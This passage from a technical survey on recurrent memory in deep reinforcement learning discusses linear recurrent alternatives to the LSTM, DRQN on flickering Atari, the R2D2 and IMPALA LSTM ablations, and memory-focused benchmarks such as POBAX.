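PQN suits simulators that can run a thousand copies of a task at once. A single physical robot produces experience slowly, and discarding each step after a few updates would be wasteful, so replay, stored states and burn-in are still worthwhile in that setting.

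### Alternatives to the LSTM

An LSTM has to process a sequence one step at a time, because its gates depend on the previous output. Linear recurrent networks avoid this. In the simplest case, a memory follows $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $a_t$ and $b_t$ do not depend on $h_{t-1}$. Two steps then combine into one step of the same form:

$$h_t = (a_t a_{t-1})\,h_{t-2} + (a_t b_{t-1} + b_t)$$

A processor can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 steps then takes on the order of ten rounds of parallel work, while an LSTM has to process all 1,024 steps one after another.

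Wang and colleagues use the linear recurrent unit (LRU) alongside the GRU. Each of the LRU's memory values is a complex number. At every step, the network multiplies this number by a constant and adds a weighted combination of the new inputs. The size of the constant sets how quickly the value fades, and its angle sets how the value rotates. Ordinary nonlinear layers before and after the LRU can supply the nonlinearity that its memory lacks. Wang and colleagues trained both types of memory with PQN and found that versions with frozen random recurrent weights often did about as well.

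Linear memories are also fast enough to make DRQN's first option, training on whole episodes, practical again. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (Morad, Lu and colleagues, 2024) joins complete episodes into one long sequence, with a marker that resets the memory at the start of each episode. Because every episode is included from its first step, the method needs no stored states or burn-in, and backpropagation can reach from the last step of an episode to the first.

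Morad and colleagues compared training on whole episodes with the usual practice of cutting episodes into segments. They tested four kinds of linear memory with a version of DQN with replay, using ten seeds per task. Training on whole episodes required less experience in nearly every case, even compared with segments of 100 steps. Longer segments always did better than shorter ones. Segments still worked reasonably well on a CartPole task that hides velocity, where two steps of memory are enough. The two methods took almost the same time to train, about 886 seconds each on one task.

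Morad and colleagues also measured how strongly each past observation affected the final Q-value in a task where only the last ten observations matter. For one of the four memory models, after training on ten-step segments, roughly 90% of this influence came from observations more than ten steps old. They blame truncated backpropagation, since training on short segments never teaches the network to ignore what came before them. This can only be part of the explanation, because networks trained on whole episodes also responded to observations much older than the last ten.

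These alternatives have not replaced the LSTM. Clark and colleagues tested four kinds of memory in RISE, each with a context of 160 frames. The LSTM scored highest, and none of the others ran faster. A Transformer, which compares every step in its context with every other, and Mamba, a linear memory, both scored slightly lower and took longer. A memory designed for reinforcement learning matched the LSTM's speed but scored lowest. The test covered five Atari games with three seeds each, and Clark and colleagues note that more tuning might help the other memories. An LSTM can't process steps in parallel, but this matters much less at 160 steps than it would at 32,000.

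Recent agents still use LSTMs, both with and without a replay memory. The recurrent PQN in *SCALAR* (2026), which combines language-model planning with learned skills, trains without one. It has a 512-unit LSTM with layer normalisation and resets its hidden state at the end of each episode. The agent in *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps a replay memory and follows R2D2 in using an LSTM, stored recurrent states and a short burn-in.

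## Atari experiments with frames hidden at random

Hausknecht and Stone built DRQN to test whether a recurrent layer could replace DQN's frame stack. Four frames are nearly enough for most ordinary Atari games, so Hausknecht and Stone blanked the whole screen with probability one half at each step. This version, known as flickering Atari, became a standard test for agents with memory.

### Flickering Pong

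Hausknecht and Stone trained three networks on flickering Pong: DRQN with one frame per step, the standard DQN with a stack of four frames, and a DQN with a stack of ten. DRQN backpropagates through ten steps, so it trains on the same length of history as the ten-frame DQN. Training lasted 10 million iterations, with a ten-game evaluation every 50,000. A Pong score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21.

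DRQN, which received one frame at a time, scored 12.1, while DQN scored −9.9, a difference of 22 points. The paper's table does not specify which DQN this was, but in slides presented in November 2015, Hausknecht and Stone identified it as the version that received ten frames at once. The four-frame DQN scored even lower.

The standard deviations are small by comparison, at 2.2 points for DRQN and 3.3 for DQN. They probably measure how much one trained network's score varied from game to game. Hausknecht and Stone do not report repeating the training with other seeds, so the results do not show how much a second training run would have differed.

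### How often is the velocity missing?

An agent needs at least two visible frames to estimate the ball's velocity. A stack of $n$ frames has $2^n$ equally likely patterns of visible and blank frames. One of these has no visible frame and $n$ have exactly one, so

$$\Pr(\text{fewer than two visible}) = \frac{n+1}{2^n}$$

| Frames in the stack | None visible | Fewer than two visible | Fewer than three visible |
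|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.3% | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |

The four-frame DQN cannot estimate velocity from its input almost a third of the time, which is a good explanation for its poor play. The ten-frame DQN cannot do so only 1.1% of the time. Detecting a bounce may take three visible frames, but its input contains fewer than three only 5.5% of the time. Missing information therefore explains little of its score of −9.9, since the network usually had enough information but did not learn to use it well.

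A likely reason is that the useful frames keep changing position in the stack. In ordinary Pong, the two newest frames are always in the same two positions, so a filter that subtracts one frame from the other always works. With flicker, the two latest visible frames can be in any of 45 pairs of positions in a ten-frame stack. The network has to find the right pair, compare the ball's positions and allow for the number of steps between them. A recurrent network can instead apply one rule at every step, correcting its estimate when the ball is visible and moving the estimate forward when it is not. Hausknecht and Stone found that the ten-frame DQN learned filters that respond to velocity, though perhaps less reliable ones than in ordinary Pong.

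Differences other than recurrence may account for part of the gap between the two networks. DRQN has several times as many weights, learns from several errors per replayed sequence, and can carry information for more than ten steps during play.

### Nine other games

Pong was the exception among the games Hausknecht and Stone tested. They also compared the networks on nine other games, with and without flicker. In their slides, they label the DQN as the ten-frame version in both cases.

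| Game | DRQN, all frames shown | DQN, all frames shown | DRQN, half hidden | DQN, half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3,534 | 3,653 | 4,319 | 5,268 |
| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
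| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

DRQN had the higher average score on four of the ten flickering games, and DQN on the other six. Only two of the differences were statistically significant: DRQN's lead on Pong and DQN's lead on Beam Rider. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence "confers no systematic benefit" over stacking frames.

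Several of these games were unlikely to show a benefit from recurrence. Hiding half the frames of Asteroids left both networks' scores almost unchanged, and both scored higher on Centipede with flicker than without it, though Centipede scores vary so much that this may be chance. If hiding half the frames barely lowers an agent's score, a better way of filling the gaps cannot raise it much. Pong is different because nearly everything depends on one fast ball, and a small error in predicting where it will arrive loses a point.

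With every frame visible, DRQN's clearest win was on Frostbite. Its score jumped after about 12,000 episodes, when it learned to finish the first level reliably. This was probably not a lucky run, because Zhu and colleagues later trained three recurrent Q-networks on ordinary Frostbite and all three scored above 2,200. But they did not train a frame-stacking DQN under the same conditions, so their results do not show that recurrence caused the high scores. Flicker eliminated DRQN's lead on Frostbite, though one would expect it to widen the lead if the lead came from handling missing information.

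DRQN also beat DQN on ordinary Double Dunk but did much worse on Beam Rider. Its lead on Chopper Command means little, because the original DQN scored 6,687 on that game, more than four times the score of the DQN that Hausknecht and Stone trained.

Hausknecht and Stone also gave the LSTM a stack of four frames at every step, so that the convolutions could detect velocity and the LSTM could track longer patterns. They report no improvement on the games they tested, and suggest that the larger network may have overfitted its training experience.

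Because there are so few clear differences, the choice of games can determine which network appears better. This can also happen when neither network is recurrent. Castro found that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, can change dramatically depending on which Atari games are used.

### Changing the visibility after training

A real sensor may become more or less reliable after training ends. Hausknecht and Stone tested the effect of such a change by varying the proportion of visible frames for networks they had trained on flickering Pong, without training them further.

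DRQN's score rose as more frames became visible and was nearly perfect when all of them were. The ten-frame DQN did best at slightly above the 50% visibility it had trained on, then got worse as more frames became visible. With every frame visible, it had a complete record of the last ten steps and still played badly, which is the best evidence that its problem was not a lack of information.

Only one in 1,024 of the DQN's training inputs had all ten frames visible, and the average input had five. The first convolutional layer sums weighted contributions from every frame in the stack, so doubling the number of visible frames can push its outputs well outside their usual range. DRQN receives one frame at a time, and half of its training frames were fully visible. Long runs of visible frames were just as rare in its training, but each step in such a run resembles those it trained on as long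 as its hidden state stays accurate.

The reverse test took networks trained on the nine ordinary games and hid some frames during evaluation. Both networks lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share of its score at every level of visibility. Even with 90% of frames visible, neither network kept more than about 70% of its original score on average.

A frame stack is at a disadvantage here because a blank frame stays in the input until it leaves the window. With 10% of frames hidden, a ten-frame stack contains at least one blank 65% of the time, and a four-frame stack 34% of the time. DRQN's input is blank only 10% of the time, although a blank frame can still affect later steps through the hidden state. The averages may be misleading because scores on Double Dunk and Ice Hockey are negative, so a worse result would be a larger percentage of the original, and the paper does not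 explain how it handled this.

Neither network had trained on blank frames before this second test, so it measures tolerance of an unexpected fault, not which network would learn better if the fault were present from the start. *Reinforcement learning with world model* (2019) repeated both kinds of comparison in MuJoCo, a simulator for walking robots and similar bodies, again with observations hidden half the time. A recurrent agent given one observation per step did better than a frame-stacking agent when both trained with flicker, and it kept more of its performance when flicker appeared only after training. However, the recurrent agent used a learned model of its environment, so recurrence may not explain the whole difference.

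### Later agents on flickering games

Zhu and colleagues tested ADRQN, the version of DRQN that also receives its past actions, on five flickering games. The final version of their paper compares ADRQN with DRQN and DDRQN, averaging each score over 50 test games. DDRQN also receives past actions but processes them separately from the images.

| Game, half the frames hidden | DRQN | DDRQN | ADRQN |
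|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.6 | 1.9 | 7 |
| Chopper Command | 1,090 | 1,040 | 1,608 |
| Asteroids | 871 | 1,033 | 1,040 |
| Double Dunk | −14.4 | −13 | −13 |
| Frostbite | 674 | 393 | 2,003 |

With every frame visible, the three networks scored about the same. With frames hidden at random, ADRQN did much better than the other two on Frostbite and somewhat better on Pong and Chopper Command. DDRQN also received past actions, but it did barely better than DRQN on Pong and worse on Frostbite, so access to past actions alone cannot explain ADRQN's lead. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lead to pairing each action with the observation that followed, though chance differences between training runs could also have contributed.

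They also repeated the tests that change visibility after training. On Pong, all three networks trained with flicker improved as more frames became visible. The networks trained on full screens all declined sharply when frames disappeared, though ADRQN declined somewhat less than the others.

In *Deep Variational Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, Igl, Zintgraf and colleagues (2018) trained a recurrent agent with an actor-critic method, which adjusts a policy directly and uses estimated values to judge its actions. At each step, the agent received one frame and its previous action. On flickering Pong it averaged 19.3 over five seeds, close to the maximum of 21. This shows that hiding half the frames leaves enough information for nearly perfect play, and that DRQN's 12.1 was well short of what a recurrent network can achieve. On flickering Frostbite, however, the same agent scored only 259,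 so combining past actions with a recurrent layer was not enough to reproduce ADRQN's success on that game.

Igl and colleagues then made the environment less predictable by giving each action a 25% chance of repeating. The recurrent agent's Pong score fell to 6.3, while its averages on the other nine games changed by at most about 12%. An unexpected repeat moves the paddle further than planned, and the agent cannot see this if the next frame is blank. The agent may also have learned to exploit the regular timing of the original game.

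Their own method, deep variational reinforcement learning (DVRL), still scored 18.2 under these conditions. It learns a model of the environment and uses it to maintain an approximate belief about the game's hidden state, made up of 15 weighted guesses. DVRL did significantly better than the simpler recurrent agent on five of the ten games. Both agents had access to the same history, so the advantage came from how DVRL learned to summarise it.

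On flickering Chopper Command, Igl and colleagues also found that both agents improved when backpropagation covered more time steps. Cutting the average length to two steps hurt the simpler recurrent agent more.

*Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) returned to Q-learning by adding an LSTM to Rainbow. After 2.5 million steps, this agent averaged −7 on flickering Pong over ten seeds. A second agent, which trained its recurrent memory to predict the next observation and reward, averaged −2. The 95% confidence intervals extended about 7 and 6 points on either side of these averages, so the Pong results don't establish which agent was better. The second agent had the higher average on eight of ten flickering games and was clearly better on Centipede, but it was clearly worse on Ms. Pacman.

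These recurrent agents all received single frames and lost half of them, yet their Pong scores varied enormously:

| Recurrent agent | Learning method | Flickering Pong |
|---|---|---|
| DRQN, Hausknecht and Stone | Q-learning | 12.1 |
| DRQN, Zhu and colleagues | Q-learning | 1.6 |
| ADRQN, Zhu and colleagues | Q-learning | 7 |
| Rainbow with an LSTM | Q-learning, 2.5 million steps | −7 |
| Recurrent agent, Igl and colleagues | Actor-critic | 19.3 |
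| The same, with random action repeats | Actor-critic | 6.3 |

The range is 26 points, wider than the 22-point gap between DRQN and the ten-frame DQN. Even the two DRQN results differ by more than 10 points, although both networks had the same basic design. DVRL, which reached 20.1 on the version without action repeats, scored −20 when *Learning Causal State Representations* tested it after 2.5 million steps. Training time, the learning algorithm and implementation details clearly have large effects. Hausknecht and Stone's single score of −9.9 is therefore weak evidence about how well a ten-frame stack could do with better training. The later Atari studies do not settle that question, because they mostly compare recurrent agents with one another or with agents that maintain an explicit belief.

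### How flicker differs from occlusion

Flickering Pong shows that a recurrent Q-network can learn to combine several incomplete observations and act on the result. It provides little evidence of how well the network remembers information for long periods, because a run of blank frames lasts two steps on average, or about 0.13 seconds of play if the agent acts on every fourth frame. Only about one run in a thousand lasts longer than ten steps, or two-thirds of a second.

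A long memory is unnecessary because, by the formula for missing velocity, the chance of having fewer than two visible frames roughly halves with each frame added to a long stack. Theory favours short windows in cases like this, where new observations quickly make old ones redundant. If each visible frame showed the entire state, flicker would satisfy the observability condition of Golowich and colleagues with $c = ½$. In a T-maze, by contrast, no later observation provides the information given by the sign at the entrance.

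Random blanking also does not depend on what is happening in the game. Flicker hides the ball equally often wherever it is, whereas a parked van may hide a pedestrian just when a driver most needs to see them. Because the whole screen goes blank, the agent can easily tell that information is missing. The agent cannot do anything to see more, whereas a robot can move to look around an obstacle.

Other modified games come closer to real occlusion by hiding only part of the screen. *An Approach to Partial Observability in Games* (2021) used masks that reveal only a third of the Pong screen at a time. *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (Shao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) lets the agent move the visible area, so it has to decide where to look as well as how to play. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* pairs each partially observable game with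 a fully observable version, so researchers can measure how much an agent's performance drops when information is missing.

*Discriminative Particle Filter Reinforcement Learning for Complex Partial Observations* (2020) calls flicker "a simple form of partial observability" and adds difficulty by playing random videos behind the game. Its belief-tracking agent significantly outperformed DVRL on seven of ten games with these backgrounds. The videos make the relevant objects harder to pick out, but the agent does not have to remember those objects for longer.

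*Informed POMDP* (2023) questions whether flickering Atari is a relevant test of partial observability. It gave Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment, extra information about the state during training. This improved results on only 6 of 12 games, though it should have helped consistently if hidden information were the main obstacle. *Informed POMDP* suggests that flicker leaves too little uncertainty for the extra information to be useful, and that the added prediction task may have interfered with training.

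## What happens when recurrence is removed from large Atari agents

Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic benefit from recurrence on Atari, even with half the frames hidden. Four years later, Kapturowski and colleagues trained R2D2, a much larger agent, on 57 ordinary Atari games with every frame visible. But when they removed the LSTM and retrained the agent with the other settings unchanged, its median score fell by more than two-thirds.

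### The 57-game ablation

Atari scores use different scales, so researchers usually convert them to human-normalised scores before averaging:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

Scores are scaled so that random play is 0% and a human reference player is 100%. The highest possible score varies widely between games. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Skiing, random play scores −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and a perfect run −3,272. A perfect run in Skiing is therefore only 108% on this scale, whereas one agent in the paper's comparison reached 27,469% on Beam Rider.

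R2D2's median score over the 57 games was 1,920.6% with the LSTM and 589.2% without it. The mean was 4,024.9% with it and 1,974.4% without. The median is the score on the game ranked 29th, so it can jump when scores on a few games near the middle change. A few huge scores can dominate the mean, and 27,469% on one game adds 482 points to it. Both statistics fell by at least half without the LSTM, so the choice of statistic is unlikely to have produced the effect.

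*Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced R2D2's predecessor, Ape-X, which has the same division between many actors and one learner but no recurrence. With 360 actors and 22.8 billion frames per game, Ape-X reached a median of 434.1%. R2D2 without its LSTM did only moderately better, losing about 90% of its lead over Ape-X. R2D2 also differs from Ape-X in how it scales rewards and how far ahead it looks, and these changes may account for much of the remaining lead. They could contribute more when an LSTM is present, so the LSTM alone may not account for the full 90%.

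The size of the drop surprised Kapturowski and colleagues because both versions received a stack of four frames, which makes nearly all the games close to fully observable. Unlike the LSTM in DRQN, R2D2's did not have to infer velocity. Hausknecht and Stone had earlier found no improvement from adding an LSTM, unrolled over ten steps, to four-frame stacks. R2D2 trained on sequences of 80 steps, started them from stored states with burn-in, and learned from far more experience. Any of these differences could explain why combining an LSTM with stacked frames worked so much better in 2019.

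### Cutting the history during play

An agent with an LSTM may or may not use it to remember anything old. Kapturowski and colleagues tested this by limiting how far back trained agents could draw on their observations. At each step of play, they set the hidden state from $k$ steps earlier to zero and ran the network forward over the last $k$ observations:

$$h_{t-k} = 0, \qquad h_i = f(h_{i-1}, o_i, a_{i-1}) \quad \text{for } i = t-k+1, \ldots, t$$

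With $k = 20$, nothing older than about 20 steps could affect the Q-values. Because the network was not retrained, any change in its play came from the shorter history.

The experiment compared an agent trained with zero start states to one trained with stored start states on each of two contrasting tasks. In Ms. Pac-Man, four frames show nearly everything, and R2D2 played very well. In a DeepMind Lab water maze, the agent has to find a hidden platform and remember where it was.

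Scores fell gradually on both tasks as the history got shorter. The Q-values also moved further from those computed with the full history, and the agents less often chose the action they would have chosen with it. So the agents depended on information from outside the four-frame stack, even on Ms. Pac-Man.

The agents trained with stored states relied more on memory, so their scores dropped much faster than those of the agents trained with zero states. Kapturowski and colleagues conclude that training with zero states limits how well a network learns to use its memory. The water maze results support this, because the stored-state agent also did better there when it had the full history. On Ms. Pac-Man, the two training methods gave similar scores with the full history, so heavier reliance on memory brought no clear advantage.

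The zero-state agents should also cope better because every training sequence started them from an empty memory in the middle of a game, as the test did. The stored-state agents had no such practice. Their hidden states under the test were unlike those they had trained with, and a network can play badly from an unfamiliar hidden state even if the missing information was of little use. The test therefore shows that a trained R2D2 relies on its memory, but not how well an agent could have played Ms. Pac-Man if it had learned without one.

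### Four explanations for the gap

One possible explanation for the gap in the ablation is that the LSTM supplies information that four frames lack. Such information rarely changes the best action, as concluded earlier, but even a small amount of it could produce a gap this large. Many Atari games continue until the player runs out of lives, and at R2D2's level of play, rare mistakes determine the score. If better memory reduces an agent's fatal mistakes from one in every 1,000 steps to one in every 3,000, the agent survives three times as long and may score about three times as much.

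Kapturowski and colleagues suggest that recurrent training also teaches the network better features. They point to Breakout, where the feed-forward version did worse although the game does not obviously require memory. Backpropagation through time may explain this, because an error at one step also changes how the convolutional layers process earlier images, so they learn to extract details that will matter later. A feed-forward network adjusts its features only for the step at which the error occurs. The ablation cannot separate this effect from the benefit of memory, because removing the LSTM removes both.

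The LSTM also adds capacity. DRQN's LSTM, for example, has almost five times as many weights as the layer it replaced. A larger feed-forward network might recover some of the lost score, but the R2D2 ablation did not test one with about as many weights as the recurrent agent.

Finally, R2D2's settings may suit a recurrent network better than a feed-forward one. Each batch contains 64 sequences of 80 consecutive steps. A recurrent network needs such sequences, but they handicap a feed-forward one. Ape-X's batches of 512 separately drawn steps had fewer examples but much more variety. R2D2 also assigns priorities to whole sequences, so its feed-forward version could not concentrate on the individual steps with the largest errors. These settings cannot have been disastrous, because the feed-forward version still beat Ape-X. But they are a poor choice for a feed-forward agent, and a version tuned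 separately might have scored well above 589.2%.

The feed-forward results also come from a single seed. Chance is unlikely to explain a threefold difference in the median across 57 games, each with a separately trained agent, but it could easily affect the result on any one game, including Breakout.

The amount of training limits how far the result applies. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained an R2D2 variant on 200 million frames per game, which they describe as about 100 times less than the original R2D2 used. That puts the original at roughly 20 billion frames. An agent with a hundredth of that experience might benefit much less from an LSTM, or not at all.

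### The same test in a policy-gradient agent

Better evidence on capacity and training time comes from a smaller agent. In *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) trained IMPALA with and without its LSTM on 20 Atari games. IMPALA is an actor-critic agent that also collects experience with many parallel actors. Their network had 15 convolutional layers followed by a 256-unit LSTM, and removing the LSTM reduced it from 1.6 million weights to 1.1 million.

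After 50 million steps, the LSTM version was clearly better on eight games and the feed-forward version on eight others. After 200 million steps, the LSTM version led on ten games and the feed-forward version on four. On Space Invaders, the feed-forward agent led by 48,150 to 12,461 at 50 million steps but then barely improved, while the LSTM agent reached 137,657 by 200 million. This fits the idea that the benefits of recurrence appear late in training, though both stages come from one set of runs.

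Irie and colleagues then tested the capacity explanation. They replaced the LSTM with a gated feed-forward layer, which brought the network to 1.7 million weights, and trained it on four games where the LSTM had won. These are the scores after 200 million steps, with two of the feed-forward agent's wins for comparison:

| Game | LSTM | No LSTM | No LSTM, more weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzerk | 1,150 | 343 | 320 |
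| Gopher | 124,914 | 61,350 | 42,851 |
| Seaquest | 12,643 | 667 | 660 |
| Space Invaders | 137,657 | 53,455 | 95,629 |
| Battlezone | 24,873 | 60,527 | – |
| James Bond | 25,106 | 56,459 | – |

The extra weights helped only on Space Invaders, where they closed only half the gap, so capacity alone does not explain the LSTM's lead on these four games. Because Irie and colleagues picked games where the LSTM was already ahead, the test cannot show how often capacity matters across Atari. It also doesn't show whether the LSTM helped by providing memory or by improving the features.

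The feed-forward agent scored a perfect 21 on Pong, so missing velocity information doesn't obviously explain its lower scores on other games. Memory may matter in Seaquest, though. A linear Transformer, which also carries a fixed-size memory from step to step but updates it differently, scored 12,425 there, almost the same as the LSTM. Both scored far above the two networks without memory. Yet on Space Invaders the linear Transformer scored only 2,333, well below the plain feed-forward network, so the kind of memory and how easily it trains can matter more than whether the agent has one.

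The scores in the table are averages over 150 test games. The reported spreads measure variation between repeated evaluations of a trained network, not between training runs, so the counts of ten and four games could change with other training seeds.

The benefit also does not extend to every collection of games. Some ProcGen games have a memory mode that enlarges the world and shows the agent only the area around it. *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023) compared LSTM and feed-forward versions of an IMPALA agent on ProcGen. They performed about equally, even in memory mode, except on Dodgeball, where the LSTM agent scored 12.7 on the training levels and the feed-forward agent 10.1. If recurrent training reliably produced better visual features, one would expect the LSTM agent to have an advantage in more of the games. However, the agents trained on 500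 levels of each game, so handling varied levels may have mattered more than the precise play that high Atari scores require.

### Leading agents after R2D2

R2D2 became the starting point for several later agents. Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019) used its learning method in SEED, a system that runs the network centrally on fast processors, and matched the best existing Atari results in half the time. Agent57 added a more elaborate exploration system and in 2020 became the first agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. It had passed the reference on 51 games after 5 billion frames, but a few very difficult games extended training to 78 billion.

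In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) reduced the requirement to 390 million frames per game with their agent MEME, or about 75 days of play compared with 41 years for Agent57. MEME has a 1,024-unit LSTM and trains on sequences of 160 steps without burn-in.

R2D2 received four frames at a time, but Agent57 and MEME receive one processed frame. The R2D2 variant of Schaul and colleagues also receives one frame at a time, in full colour and at the console's original resolution. All three agents need the LSTM to infer velocity. Removing it would therefore take away information that R2D2's feed-forward version kept, so a fair comparison with the R2D2 ablation would have to give the agent without an LSTM stacked frames.

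Recurrence may also help Agent57 and MEME explore, apart from any benefit to ordinary play. Both receive a bonus reward for reaching situations unlike those earlier in the same episode. The current screen does not show where the agent has already been, so a network that estimates this bonus from the screen alone faces aliasing even when the game itself is fully observable.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested one part of the recurrent training by doubling the span of backpropagation through time from 80 steps to 160, in both R2D2 and Agent57, on ten difficult games. Learning was slower at first but more stable later, and final scores were slightly higher. The largest gain was on Solaris, a game in which rewards can come long after the actions that earned them. This suggests that longer recurrent sequences are useful, though the longer span also changes how much experience each batch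 contains. MEME's main ablations removed several of its new components one at a time, but not the LSTM.

There are also strong agents without recurrent memory. MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, takes the last 32 frames and actions as input. It applies this model repeatedly while planning, but carries no hidden state from one real step to the next.

| Agent | Memory | Frames per input | Training frames per game | Median score |
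|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ape-X | Frame stack | 4 | 22.8 billion | 434% |
| R2D2 | LSTM and frame stack | 4 | About 20 billion | 1,921% |
| MuZero | Frame stack | 32 | 20 billion | 2,041% |
| Agent57 | LSTM | 1 | 90 billion | 1,933% |
| MEME | LSTM | 1 | 1 billion | 1,185% |
| MuZero | Frame stack | 32 | 200 million | 1,006% |
| MEME | LSTM | 1 | 200 million | 848% |

Both approaches have also been tested with less training. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, a feed-forward Q-learning agent with a four-frame stack that reached human-level performance over a set of 26 games after only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, per game. DreamerV3, from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), uses a recurrent network to model its environment and chooses actions from that network's hidden state.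 Its Atari tests include runs with the same two hours of play per game and runs with 200 million frames. BBF shows that an agent can learn many Atari games quickly without recurrence, which is consistent with four frames being nearly enough. Two hours of play is too little to show whether recurrence would raise the very high scores that agents reach after billions of frames.

### Why rankings do not isolate recurrence

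The table of agents does not isolate the effect of using an LSTM instead of a frame stack, because the agents differ in almost everything else, and those differences can affect scores just as much. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues ran three versions of R2D2, all with LSTMs, and their median scores spanned 900 percentage points. The standard version had a median of 1,936%. Changing the formula for its learning targets lowered this to 1,458%, and then letting the agent adjust its discount factor during training raised it to 2,358%.

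Differences in scoring also make the agents harder to compare. For the agents they ran, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report the highest average score reached at any point in training, which favours agents whose performance fluctuates. Their table gives MuZero a median of 2,382% after 20 billion frames, while Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues give 2,041%. The choice of statistic can also change which agent ranks higher. At 200 million frames, MuZero has a higher median than MEME, but MEME beats the human reference on more games (54 against 49). This difference reflects exploration more than memory, since the games where MuZero fails include several in which the agent rarely encounters a reward.

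Comparisons within a single agent are more informative, but their results conflict. Removing the LSTM greatly lowered R2D2's scores and had mixed effects on IMPALA. Adding R2D2's method to Beyond the Rainbow lowered that agent's scores in Clark and colleagues' tests. The settings there had been chosen for an agent without recurrence, which may have biased the comparison against recurrence, the reverse of the bias in the R2D2 ablation. To separate the explanations, an experiment would have to tune both versions independently, give them the same number of weights and train each with several seeds. It would also need a feed-forward version with a much longer frame stack, which would have access to older information without the LSTM's way of learning from it.

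## Benchmarks built to need memory

Removing the LSTM from an Atari agent takes away its memory, but it also changes the number of weights and how the rest of the network learns. Newer benchmarks try to separate these effects by changing the task instead of the agent. They pair a task that hides specific information with a version in which the agent can see it. If hiding the information barely lowers an agent's score, memory is unlikely to be the reason a recurrent agent scores higher.

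### Recurrent agents that beat agents with full information

Tao and colleagues tested memory in masked continuous control, where an agent moves a simulated body and the benchmark hides either all the positions or all the velocities. They trained three agents with PPO, using 30 seeds each: a recurrent agent that received the masked observation, a memoryless agent that received the same observation, and a memoryless agent that received the full observation. On most of the tasks, the recurrent agent beat even the memoryless agent with the full observation. These tasks included controlling a four-legged "ant" and a two-legged walker when only positions were visible.

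Memory cannot explain this result. At best, it lets an agent work out what the mask hides and so match an agent that sees everything. The recurrent network must have learned better for some other reason, perhaps because its layers suited the task or were easier to train. Comparing only the two masked agents would have made the whole difference look like an effect of memory.

Ordinary training settings can also produce large differences in performance. In a grid maze, Tao and colleagues compared 64 parallel copies of the environment with 256, keeping the total number of steps the same. Agents generally did better with more copies, which give larger batches but fewer updates. On the walker with only velocities visible, widening the network from 32 to 64 units helped, and widening it to 256 helped further, though by less. If a recurrent agent is wider than the memoryless one, or its settings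 happen to suit it better, the comparison partly measures the effects of width or settings.

Earlier comparisons disagreed about how much memory helps. In 2022, Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov argued that plain recurrent agents can be a strong baseline on many POMDPs. Tao and colleagues cite their work as evidence that scores on such benchmarks sometimes depend more on implementation details than on how an agent handles hidden information. In 2023, Morad and others released POPGym, a collection of small partially observable tasks, and used it to compare many kinds of memory. The GRU performed best, but the results also suggested that memory does not help in games such as Battleship, even though an agent without memory cannot know where it has already fired. Tao and colleagues attribute such results to untuned settings. When they tuned each agent separately, those with memory did better at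 Battleship than the one without.

### What makes a task "memory improvable"

Tao and colleagues call a task memory improvable if an agent with more information about the state does clearly better than one with less, with everything else roughly equal. The two agents' scores set a ceiling and a floor. An agent with memory gets the same observations as the less informed agent, so any improvement over the floor is probably due to its memory. If the floor and ceiling are close, the task is a poor test of memory, however much information it hides.

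Their benchmark, POBAX, consists of tasks that pass this test. One is RockSample, in which a rover must collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, using a sensor that becomes less reliable with distance. At distance $d$, the probability of a correct reading is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + 2^{-d/d_{\max}}\right)$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest distance possible on the grid. A reading is always correct when the rover is on the rock and correct 75% of the time from the greatest distance. If good and bad rocks are equally common, two independent "good" readings from that distance make it 90% likely that the rock is good. The rover therefore benefits from remembering its readings, and it has to do so for 11 or 15 rocks at once.

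Tao and colleagues tested three agents with memory, again with 30 seeds. The first was PPO with a GRU. The second added a training objective that compares two estimates of value, which should agree if the memory contains everything relevant. The last was PPO with Transformer-XL, a Transformer that keeps its internal results from earlier stretches of experience. All three did better than the memoryless agent across the benchmark and worse than the ceiling. Tao and colleagues left out a third, larger maze because none of the three agents could learn it.

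In RockSample and the two tasks that hide a body's positions, the floor and ceiling agents differed in architecture as well as information. The ceiling agent was recurrent, because a recurrent network learned better even with the extra information, but the floor agent was not. Part of the gap between their scores may therefore come from the architecture, and a recurrent agent could score above the floor without remembering anything useful. A fairer floor would be a recurrent network whose hidden state is reset to zero at every step, which would remove the memory while keeping the architecture.

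The ceiling in RockSample is also lower than it could be, because the ceiling agent receives only the latest reading from each rock. Its score is a useful reference point, but an agent with good memory could in principle exceed it by combining several readings of the same rock.

### The same game with the state shown or hidden

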